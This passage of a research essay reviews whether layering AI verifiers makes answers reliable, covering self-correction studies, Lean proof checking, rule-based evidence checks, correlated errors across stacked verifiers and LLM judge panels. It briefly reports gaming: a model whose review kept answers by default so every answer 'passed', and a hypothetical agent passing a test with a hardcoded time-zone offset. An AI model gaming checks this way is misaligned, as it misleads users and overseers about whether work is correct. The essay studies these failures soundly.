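| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 84.5% | 18.6% | 4.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 5.8 |

The graph colouring results fit the sceptics' case well. GPT-4 accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so its acceptance was, if anything, slight evidence that a colouring was wrong. Its criticisms cited many links that did not exist in the network. The ratio for Mystery Blocksworld means little, because GPT-4 accepted only five solutions in total.

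The Game of 24 result gives sceptics weaker support. Self-checking lowered the score from 5% to 3%, yet GPT-4 was over seven times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one. If it had judged its own first answers equally well, about 29% of those it accepted would have been correct, compared with 5% of all its first answers. The score fell because the final answer counts when time runs out, even if GPT-4 has rejected every answer, and because GPT-4 tries again whenever it rejects a correct one. A loop that revises answers can therefore score lower than no checking at all, even when its verifier's acceptances are informative. Many experiments on self-correction report only the final score, so they are a poor guide to how far an acceptance can be trusted in a system that can decline to answer.

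Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, returned to Blocksworld with models from October 2024. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the rules and told it to check its plan one action at a time. For each action, it had to list the conditions, test whether they held, and write down the resulting arrangement of blocks. If it found a fault, it made a new plan. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% with a vote across five critiques of each plan. With an exact checker in the same loop, accuracy reached 91.5%, only 2.2 points higher.

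Bohnet and colleagues then tested the effect of removing parts of the instructions, using problems with up to seven blocks. With the full instructions, accuracy rose from 55.7% to 79.5%. It reached 74.4% when they left out the rules, and 64% when they also left out the three things to do for each action. When they asked only for a careful evaluation of the plan, it reached 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% for that run's first attempts. Most of the benefit disappeared when they removed the procedure rather than the rules, as one would expect if the check works by doing a calculation. A prompt that says "check this carefully" may not trigger any calculation. Blocksworld is unusually well suited to this method, though, because a short list of rules determines whether each move is legal.

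### Errors that a model could find but doesn't

A model can also miss a mistake that it knows how to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open models that answer without a long stretch of reasoning first. Tsui planted the same mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

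1 − (success rate after a mistake in the model's reply) / (success rate after the same mistake in the user's message).

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. If a model with a blind spot of that size recovered from 80% of the mistakes in users' messages, for example, it would recover from only about 28% of those in its own replies. The figure is the relative drop between these two success rates, and Tsui planted the errors, so it is not the share of their own errors that models leave uncorrected.

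The result counts against the argument that a check needs new evidence. Attributing a false sum to another speaker adds no evidence about arithmetic, yet the models corrected it far more often. Adding the word "Wait" after a planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to the example conversations used in training, which almost never show a model correcting itself. A stack that passes the draft to its verifier as someone else's text may avoid part of this blind spot, even if the verifier is another copy of the generator.

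Tsui's results on natural errors are much less reassuring. The test took mistakes that models had made in mathematics and factual questions and showed them to the same models as text from an outside source. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this share as a lower bound on the errors the models knew enough to find, and leaves open whether they knew enough to find the rest. Natural errors matter more than planted ones to someone running a stack of verifiers, because they are the errors that will occur in use.

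### Whether the old results still hold

The claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is no longer true as a general rule, but second passes still lower accuracy in many cases. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports results for 29 open models, some of them trained to reason at length, on up to three tasks each. A second pass with no outside information lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task: 10 of 28 on GSM8K, 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect, and 20 of 28 on BoolQ, where a model answers a yes-or-no question about a short passage. By the computation reply, a second pass could help on BoolQ because the model can reread the passage, but in most cases it lowered accuracy.

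Part of the explanation lies in how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers that the second pass repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, Zhang gives the change in accuracy as

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose 25.5 points because only about 17% of its first answers were right. With the same two rates, a model that started at 80% would lose about 8 points, and one that started at about 65% would break even. The more accurate a model's first answers are, the more selective a second pass must be about changing them. At the 95.5% where GPT-4 started in Huang and colleagues' test, a second pass has to repair wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to avoid lowering accuracy.

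In one of Zhang's cases, the checking was almost entirely an appearance. OLMo-3-7B was asked to keep or change each of its answers to the mathematics problems. Of the 1,301 answers that Zhang could read, the model explicitly kept 869, and the system kept the other 432 by default. Only 41% of them were right, yet an operator could have truthfully told users that every answer had passed a review.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, do some checking without being asked. They also recover better from planted mistakes, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in them. But in *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight of these models did after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of the later passes of reasoning left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The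 extra reasoning made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A check should leave a right answer unchanged, so the 90% figure doesn't prove that the checks failed, but the small gain in accuracy suggests that these models rarely find their own mistakes this way. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes an even weaker case, in which DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

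The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the record of self-correction without outside signals "mixed and often negative". Much of the variation comes from the choice of task, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found with five newer models. One of the tasks, SAT, is to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. A solution may be very hard to find, but anyone can check one by substituting the values. After a second look, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model turned a right answer into a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the formulas.

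The same procedure helped much less on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning. Two of the five models improved clearly, by 6.5 and 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, a net gain of about one point. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% right at first, then changed more than three quarters of those answers to wrong ones and gained slightly more right answers on other questions than it had lost. That looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the parts of a third, mixed benchmark where answers were easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65, although they used language models to rate how verifiable each part was.

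These experiments don't cover the most capable models of autumn 2026, and they mostly test general-purpose models rather than the specially trained proof verifiers of Shao and Kong. Newer models may well do more of the calculations that a check requires, which could help with SAT formulas because a formula contains everything needed to test an answer. It is less clear that they would do better on the village bridge, because a question about an unrecorded date lacks that information.

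## The case that reliability comes from checks outside the model

Someone with access to the parish records could settle the date of the village bridge in a few minutes. People who hold the third position think a stack needs at least one layer that makes a similar check, with a verdict that depends on the world or on formal rules such as those of arithmetic.

The formula for reliability supports them. If a verifier never accepts a wrong draft, its false-accept rate *α* is 0, and

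reliability = *pβ* / (*pβ* + (1 − *p*) × 0) = 1.

Computer scientists call such a verifier sound. Every draft it accepts is correct, so adding another verifier after it can only reject some of the correct ones. The generator's quality affects only how long the user waits, which averages 1/(*pβ*) drafts if each is a fresh attempt. A generator that is right 1% of the time would need about 100 drafts to get one past a sound verifier that accepts all correct work.

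### A model proposes and sound critics decide

The best-known advocate of this idea is the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who also worked with Stechly on the GPT-4 puzzle experiments. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, sets out his design, in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics tests it. If a critic finds a problem, the model receives that feedback and tries again.

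Suppose a user wants to visit three cities in four days for under $1,500. One critic adds up the prices, another looks up each flight in the timetable, and a third checks that no two bookings overlap. All three are ordinary programs. They form a series stack, but each tests a requirement that the others don't test, so the developer needs one critic for each requirement, and running the price critic twice would add nothing.

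The developer could instead have the model translate the problem for a conventional planning program. Kambhampati and colleagues avoid this because such programs can express only certain kinds of problem and may take too long to find an answer. They also want to use the model's guesses for other jobs, such as filling in an incomplete problem description or suggesting the rules of the domain. This is risky because a critic that applies a wrong rule will accept wrong plans.

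A follow-up, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), distinguishes the design's soundness, which comes from the critics, from its completeness, which depends on the generator. A complete system finds a plan whenever one exists. In Stechly and colleagues' experiments, for instance, GPT-4 never found a solution to 64% of the Game of 24 puzzles, even with an exact checker.

The follow-up used four planning tasks whose descriptions contained everything needed for a workable plan. Real requests are rarely so complete. If a traveller hates early flights but forgets to mention it, a plan with a 5 a.m. flight may still pass every critic.

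### A check for each stage of the work

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that search for information in several steps. It borrows the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each design stage with a test of the same scope. One verifier checks the result of each step, another checks whether the results fit together, and a third checks the final answer against the original request. At each level, ordinary code runs first, and a language-model judge evaluates only what passes. A controller enforces every rejection. After a fixed number of rejections, the system stops and reports which level failed.

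The pilot study used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and five questions that each required linking four facts. It included the first and last verifiers but not the one that checks whether the results fit together.

| Version of the agent | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| No checks, with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Program checks | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
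| Program checks, with a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Program checks and model judges, with a planner | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The agents without checks never finished. They ran until they reached a limit of 12 steps or, when Afoud and Wu removed the limit, until the company hosting the model cut them off. The checks may not have caused the rise from zero to eight, because the checked versions also had three safeguards that verified nothing. One safeguard blocked identical repeated actions, which might have prevented the endless loops by itself. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test the checks and the safeguards separately.

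The comparison between the third and fourth rows avoids this problem because both versions had the safeguards. Adding a planner, which split each question into smaller ones, reduced the number of correct answers from eight to one. One question started from the birthplace of a man called Ignacio Esparza. The agent had to work out which continent he was born on, which Italian had explored its east coast on England's behalf, and who that explorer's son was. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico, but then named the wrong navigator, Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The next step was supposed to find who had explored the coast of "the region" from the previous step. Because the previous step had produced a person instead of a region, the agent settled on James Cook, and it never corrected the error.

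Each of these results passed its own check, since it was the right kind of answer and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. Afoud and Wu argue that the missing verifier would have noticed that a person had turned up where the plan needed a region. That seems right for this example, but they didn't build the verifier, so the study doesn't establish that it would restore the lost accuracy. The planner also divided 12 steps among four smaller questions. Each got three, just enough to search once, read a page and answer. And ten runs provide little more evidence than five here, because the repeat runs reportedly reproduced the first ones exactly. (If so, it is unclear how the planning version was right an odd number of times.)

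The pilot also shows that program checks don't necessarily test correctness. Most of the checks on answers tested form, such as whether an answer existed and was of the right type. The agent once submitted a bare ellipsis as its answer, which passed all seven checks on answers but was caught by a model judge. In informal trials with larger models, the agents gave fluent but unsupported answers, and the judge rejected some that had passed every program check.

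### How a proof checker reaches its verdict

Mathematics offers much stronger checks by programs. In the programming language Lean, a theorem is a precise statement and a proof is code. Lean reduces the code to elementary inferences and tests each one against fixed logical rules. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write such proofs and Lean checks them.

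1. The user supplies a theorem in Lean with the word *sorry* where the proof should be. This is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
2. A model called the Prover sketches an argument in ordinary language and turns each step into a smaller Lean statement, again with *sorry* in place of its proof.
3. The Prover replaces the placeholders one at a time and runs Lean after each change to look for errors.
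4. When the Prover stops, a separate Verifier runs Lean on the finished file. Lean returns 1 if there is an error, 2 if the file compiles with warnings and 0 if it compiles without any.
5. The Verifier accepts the proof if and only if there is no error and the file contains neither *sorry* nor its equivalent, *admit*. A warning about style doesn't matter.

The Verifier is itself a language model, but it has almost nothing to judge because it only has to read Lean's report. Although the Prover has already used Lean, Breen and colleagues kept the Verifier because the Prover sometimes runs out of steps or stops while errors remain. The second layer adds no new method, but it is useful because it checks whether the Prover finished.

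If Lean works properly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, assumptions and axioms in the file, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many other models approved it. The Verifier's rule would still accept a file in which the Prover had weakened the theorem or declared it an axiom, so a careful user also compares the final statement with the original and lists the axioms the proof uses.

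Using Lean in this way, Claude Sonnet 4 proved 51% of a sample of 300 competition problems, compared with 5% when it had to write each proof in a single attempt without Lean. In both cases, a proof counted only if Lean accepted it, so the extra tools and attempts increased the share of problems proved, not the reliability of accepted proofs. That share can still be low. Ax-Prover with a newer model proved only 14% of PutnamBench, a harder set of 660 problems from an undergraduate competition.

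Lean can also expose gaps in human arguments. A cryptographer used Ax-Prover to check a published theorem about the branch number, a measure of how well part of a cipher resists attack. The published argument took the minimum of certain sets without showing that they were nonempty, and an empty set has no minimum. The Lean version, about 2,000 lines written over two working days, states the conditions that ensure the sets are nonempty.

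### Twenty-four altered files

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) directly compares fixed rules with model judgement. It studies computer networks in which each AI agent controls only some of the routers, so an agent can change its own router successfully without knowing whether the others responded. The paper's system, EvidenceNet, therefore collects observations from all the relevant routers before it declares a job complete. Fixed rules check where each observation came from and whether it is current, and a language model judges whether the observations support the conclusion.

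One experiment used 27 evidence files prepared with observations that were from the wrong router, substituted for the genuine ones, or out of date. A method that checked only the observations' content accepted all 27. The fixed rules rejected all 27, and adding the model verifier changed none of the decisions.

They then tested whether models could catch problems that EvidenceNet's rules didn't cover. They took six sound evidence files and made four altered copies of each. The first copy contained an outdated snapshot, and the second attributed output to a command that wasn't on the approved list. The third included a later observation that contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a router. A careful reader could have found each defect in the file itself.

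Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every file three times without knowing which were altered. Both accepted all six valid files and all 24 altered ones, so their likelihood ratio was 1. A separate rule-based checker accepted the six valid files and rejected all 24 altered ones.

Zhang, Huang and Qiu had written that checker for those four defects, so the result is weaker evidence for rules than it sounds. EvidenceNet's existing rules, which didn't cover the defects, had let all 24 files through as well. The test also involved only four kinds of defect, repeated across six tasks, and neither model was among the strongest available. The result does support their advice to write a rule for any defect that someone can define precisely, rather than hope that a model will notice it, but it gives no reason to expect rules to catch a defect that nobody has thought of.

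### When a sound check tests the wrong thing

The weak point of the third position is that a sound checker guarantees only that an output meets a specification, which may differ from what the user wanted. Let *S* mean that the output meets the specification and *W* that it does what the user wanted. The share of accepted outputs that do what the user wanted is then P(*W* | *S*), and adding more sound checks of *S* doesn't change it.

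Software tests are a common external check, and they are often faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. Each includes a software project, a bug report and tests that check whether an AI agent has fixed the bug. The set is called "Verified" because software developers screened the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The rate among the other 362 may well be lower, since OpenAI chose problems where something already seemed wrong.

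A test might reject a correct repair because, for example, it requires an error message with specific wording that isn't in the fault report. Such flaws lower the true-accept rate, and the most obvious result is wasted work. They also distort comparisons between models. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and a model that has memorized the original repair is more likely to pass an arbitrary test than one that solves the problem from scratch.

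Tests can also accept wrong repairs, which does more damage to the reliability of accepted outputs. Afoud and Wu imagine a report that a program drops the time-zone offset from its timestamps. If the test uses a single example from Paris, an agent could pass it by adding the Paris offset to every timestamp, which would be wrong in Tokyo. The project's other tests may catch this, but only if one covers another time zone. Afoud and Wu have a model judge decide whether a patch fixes the fault or only satisfies the test.

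A formal proof has the same weakness, because someone has to translate the theorem into Lean. Breen and colleagues found a mistranslated competition problem in a public collection. The original seems to have been a familiar puzzle that asks for the sum of four two-digit primes that together use each of the digits 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 once. The answer is 190 (for example, 23 + 41 + 59 + 67). The Lean version instead required each prime to be one of those digits. Only 2, 3, 5 and 7 qualify, and they add up to 17, so the claim that the sum is 190 is false. Ax-Prover detected the error and proved the claim's negation.

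That error was easy to find because it made the theorem impossible to prove. A mistranslation can also produce a theorem that is true but easier than the intended one. Worse, if the translator had listed the sum of 190 among the assumptions, the assumptions would have contradicted one another. Any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would have accepted even a proof that 1 equals 2.

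Breen and colleagues mention Lean Workbook, a collection of about 57,000 machine-translated problems. Its creators reported that 93.5% of the statements were accurate after filtering, but later researchers found further errors. Even at 93.5%, about 3,700 statements would be wrong. If a system proved accurate and inaccurate statements equally often, about 6.5% of its proofs would establish something other than the intended theorem, even though Lean had correctly accepted every proof.

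Defenders of external checks can reply that the gap is easier to deal with than the original problem. In the cryptography case, the researchers confirmed that the translated statements were right before asking for proofs. A theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands to prove, and once someone has checked the statement, Lean can test any number of attempted proofs against it. This reduces the work of checking, but a person or a model must still judge the statement and any new definitions it uses.

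### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI released AI-written mathematics with varying amounts of formal checking. In August it published solutions to ten long-standing problems, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no *sorry*, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

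Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after their release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Checking the argument in Lean would very likely have caught the error, since a proof with the wrong sign doesn't compile unless the sign makes no difference.

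OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts at the same time. According to Retraction Watch, the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that figure counts only problems found within a day, so it is a poor estimate of the error rate. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

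Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are further errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs, which are the majority. People can check those only if they can understand the manuscripts, and the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the one on one of his favourite problems.

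A Lean proof doesn't always verify the paper published with it, either. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof may still establish the theorem, but the paper that mathematicians are studying has not been formally checked.

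### Where no external check exists

Most questions people ask a research assistant have no test suite or formal statement. For instance, no program can decide whether a company's accounts are misleading. Advocates of external checks reply that developers can usually make part of such a task checkable. A program can add up the figures in the accounts and confirm that each quoted number appears in the company's filings, which leaves less for a model or a person to judge.

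*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 mathematics problems that require an explicit object, such as a colouring or a tiling, as well as a proof. A model judge graded the proofs, and a program checked the objects. GPT-5.5 earned 72.3% of the marks for its proofs, but its score fell to 68.4% when the researchers marked down high-scoring proofs whose object had failed the program's check. When they read such proofs, they often found a hidden gap, such as a claim that an object exists without a clear explanation of how to build it.

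The method has two limits. The program recognises only objects in the format it expects, so it rejects a valid construction that a model describes in another way. It may also check only part of the answer. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a large grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. A program can check that a tiling meets these conditions, but showing that no valid tiling uses fewer tiles takes a proof, which the model judge still has to assess.

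Advocates also accept human experts as verifiers. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* allows them in place of programs, although people can make mistakes and so don't provide the same guarantee. OpenAI is using human experts to check a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until it is released, other mathematicians cannot repeat the check.

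If no suitable verifier exists, the system can decline to answer. Afoud and Wu want an agent to return either an answer accepted by named verifiers or a statement of which check failed. They also suggest using model judges during development and writing a program check for each mistake the judges repeatedly catch. One such check, a rule against the bare ellipsis, took three lines of code. They would keep judges in the finished system for questions of meaning that no rule can settle, such as whether the evidence supports an answer.

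Critics can object that this makes a system reliable mainly by restricting what it will do. A strict version of the position would also discard useful information. Hegde's test with altered problems needed no outside record, yet its likelihood ratio of about 3.3 would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 77%. That is much less certain than a theorem checked in Lean, but many users would prefer an answer with a stated 77% chance of being correct to no answer.

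## Whether the layers miss the same errors

In the running example, one layer raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 77%, and five independent layers raise it to 99.8%. The 99.8% figure depends on each layer accepting 30% of the wrong drafts that reach it, however many layers have already accepted them. Much of the disagreement about stacking is over whether real verifiers behave this way. One reason to doubt it is that a wrong draft that one verifier has accepted is usually harder to catch than one that hasn't been checked.

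### The drafts that survive

Suppose half of the 500 wrong drafts contain plain mistakes, such as a total that doesn't add up, and each layer accepts 10% of these. The other half contain subtle mistakes, such as a misread source, and each layer accepts 50% of those. The average is still 30%, so the first layer passes 150 wrong drafts, 25 with plain mistakes and 125 with subtle ones. The second layer accepts 65 of the 150, or 43%, where an independent layer would have accepted 45. The third layer accepts 48% of what remains. The acceptance rate rises, even though each layer is as accurate as before on both kinds of mistake, because the earlier layers have removed most of the plain ones.

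Han calls this a survivorship effect and gives a formula for it. Let *α* be the chance that a layer accepts one particular wrong draft. That draft passes *k* layers with probability *α*ᵏ, if the layers' verdicts on it are otherwise independent. Let *m*ₖ be the average of *α*ᵏ over all the generator's wrong drafts. If every correct draft passes, then

reliability after *k* layers = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*ₖ).

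In the example, *m*₂ is the average of 0.1² and 0.5², which is 0.13, so reliability after two layers is 88.5% instead of the 91.7% for independent layers. If *α* were 0.3 for every wrong draft, *m*ₖ would be 0.3ᵏ and the formula would give the same reliability as for independent layers.

The more *α* varies from draft to draft, the more two layers' verdicts on wrong drafts correlate. Han measures this by

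*ρ* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)),

which is 0 for independent layers and 1 for layers that always give the same verdict. It is about 0.19 in the example. Han works through a case in which it is 0.3, the average false-accept rate is again 30%, and *α* varies smoothly between 0 and 1.

| Layer | Share of the wrong drafts reaching it that it accepts | Reliability with correlated layers | Reliability with independent layers |
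|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2nd | 51% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3rd | 62% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5th | 74% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10th | 86% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

The two versions agree at the first layer. After five layers, wrong answers are 20 times as common with correlated layers as the independent formula predicts, and after ten they are about 3,000 times as common. Exceeding 99.9% takes six independent layers but about 64 correlated ones.

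The table still gives some support for stacking, since ten mediocre, correlated layers raise reliability from 50% to 98.2%. But a correlation of 0.3 may be too low for a stack that runs one model several times. In Kong and colleagues' test of their proof verifier, about two-thirds of the invalid proofs that a typical run accepted were accepted by all eight runs. Han's model reproduces that result with a correlation of roughly 0.8, although the test was too small to estimate the number precisely.

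In a July 2026 preprint, Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. In one trial, Han simulated verdicts with a known correlation, fitted the model to eight verdicts per wrong answer, and predicted 95.4% reliability after five layers, against a true value of 95.3%. This is a good test of the mathematics but no evidence about real verifiers, because Han generated the data from the same model used for the prediction.

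### Blind spots and lost correct answers

Some errors may get past every layer every time. If the layers always accept 50 of the 500 wrong drafts, then at least 50 of the accepted drafts will be wrong and reliability can't exceed 500/550, or 90.9%, even with a thousand layers. In general, if *s* is the share of wrong drafts in this blind spot, Han's formula gives a ceiling of

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

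With *s* at 10%, the whole stack can add at most 2.30 to the log-odds. Two independent layers from the earlier example add 2.41.

If the layers accept those 50 drafts 97% of the time instead of always, the ceiling rises to 100% in theory, but about 27 of the drafts still get through 20 layers. Han found that five verdicts per error were too few to tell these two cases apart.

So far the layers have accepted every correct draft. Han then considers a verifier that accepts 67% of correct drafts on average but is more likely to accept some than others. It treats wrong drafts as in the table. Reliability starts at 69.0%, peaks at 78.7% after five layers, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. The formula for independent layers predicts 98.2% after five and almost 100% after twenty.

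The decline happens because the stack selects among correct drafts as well as wrong ones. The sixth layer would accept 77.7% of the wrong drafts that survived five layers, but only 76.5% of the correct ones. Its likelihood ratio is therefore just below 1, compared with 2.2 for the same verifier on fresh drafts. The stack also rejects most correct drafts. Only 18% pass five layers, and 1% pass twenty.

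Whether this happens to a real stack depends on which are rarer, correct drafts that nearly always pass or wrong ones that do. Han constructed an example in which the correct ones are rarer. Kong and colleagues' verifier did not have this problem, because requiring eight acceptances barely lowered its true-accept rate. Han's example is therefore better read as a warning that a deep stack can do harm than as a prediction that it will.

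### Nine judges and two votes

Most measurements on real models come from panels that vote rather than series stacks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine language models from seven companies. Each model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies that a man is making music but leaves open whether he is indoors. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

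Kohli recorded which pairs each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges. The average, written *φ*, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*).

For nine judges, that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, and the first five already provide 1.96. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*φ*, so even an unlimited number of judges with this average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

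The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8%. If the judges had made the same kinds of mistakes but independently of each other, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli's simulation allowed for some pairs being harder than others, but this explained little of the gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one.

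Kohli also reports that when all nine judges chose the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, which should be more worrying to a user who sees that a panel was unanimous. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

The best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two other sets of sentences, and by 2.8 points on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. An operator would need labelled data to identify the best judge, so a panel can still be sensible for someone who has none.

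Weighting the judges did not help much. The Dawid–Skene method, which makes the same independence assumption as Weaver, scored 70.7% on the main set, below a simple vote. When Kohli used the correct labels to set the weights, accuracy rose only to 72.2%.

### Ambiguous questions and older models

Many of these "errors" are arguably reasonable readings of unclear sentences. Kohli deliberately took a third of the pairs from those that people disagreed about most. If 49 out of 100 people choose one label and 47 choose another, nine judges who choose the second label are counted as making the same mistake nine times. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the most disputed third, and on 22 of them no label had the support of half the people.

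Kohli tests how much this matters in two ways. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each pair and calculated their effective votes in the same way, getting 5.8 on the main set and 4.8 and 4.0 on the other two. Because those labels were drawn independently, the shortfall from ten must come from some pairs being more disputed than others. Ambiguity therefore accounts for a good part of the panel's low count, but the models still fall well below the human figures.

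Another objection is that several of the judges, such as GPT-4o, were old by the time Kohli's paper appeared in May 2026. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calculated the same kind of correlation for 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these models answered questions instead of judging other models' answers. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, so there is no sign that newer models err more independently.

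*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, with ten open models worth 3.51 independent votes. It also gives an example of how a panel's size can mislead. Ten judges compared 100 pairs of responses, casting 1,000 votes. A test that treated the votes as independent gave a *z*-score of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52, which is below the threshold.

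### A panel that beat its members

The best evidence that a small number of effective votes can still be worth having comes from *SynthAVE*, an Amazon study by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026). Models checked claims about 12,726 products against the products' descriptions. If a description mentions a laptop stand's silver finish, the claim that it is silver is correct, the claim that it is black is incorrect, and the claim that it weighs 1.2 kg is unknown. Seven models, each with three prompts, made up a panel of 21 judges.

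The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, which gives the 21 judges about 2.6 effective votes. The majority was still right 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Kohli's panel had a similar number of effective votes, but it barely beat its best member on one set of sentences and lost to it on the others. The number of effective votes is a poor guide to whether a panel will beat its members, because that also depends on how accurate the members are and whether their mistakes fall on different items.

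Scarinci and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this result. Each synthetic description came with an intended label. When the panel's majority agreed with that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, the researchers accepted the label without human review. An expert decided only the rest. This method counts the majority as right on every accepted label and any dissenting judge as wrong.

An annotator later checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. This audit implies that about 2% of the whole dataset has a wrong label that the panel shares, and correcting those labels would lower the panel's score to about 93%. The best judge's corrected score could be anywhere from 90% to 94%, depending on how many of those items it judged correctly. It probably made most of the same mistakes as the panel, which would keep the panel ahead, but the published figures don't prove that it did.

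### Different ways of counting

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models judge the same three collections of sentences that Kohli used. By Kohli's formula, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, about the same as Kohli's panel, which had fewer than a third as many judges.

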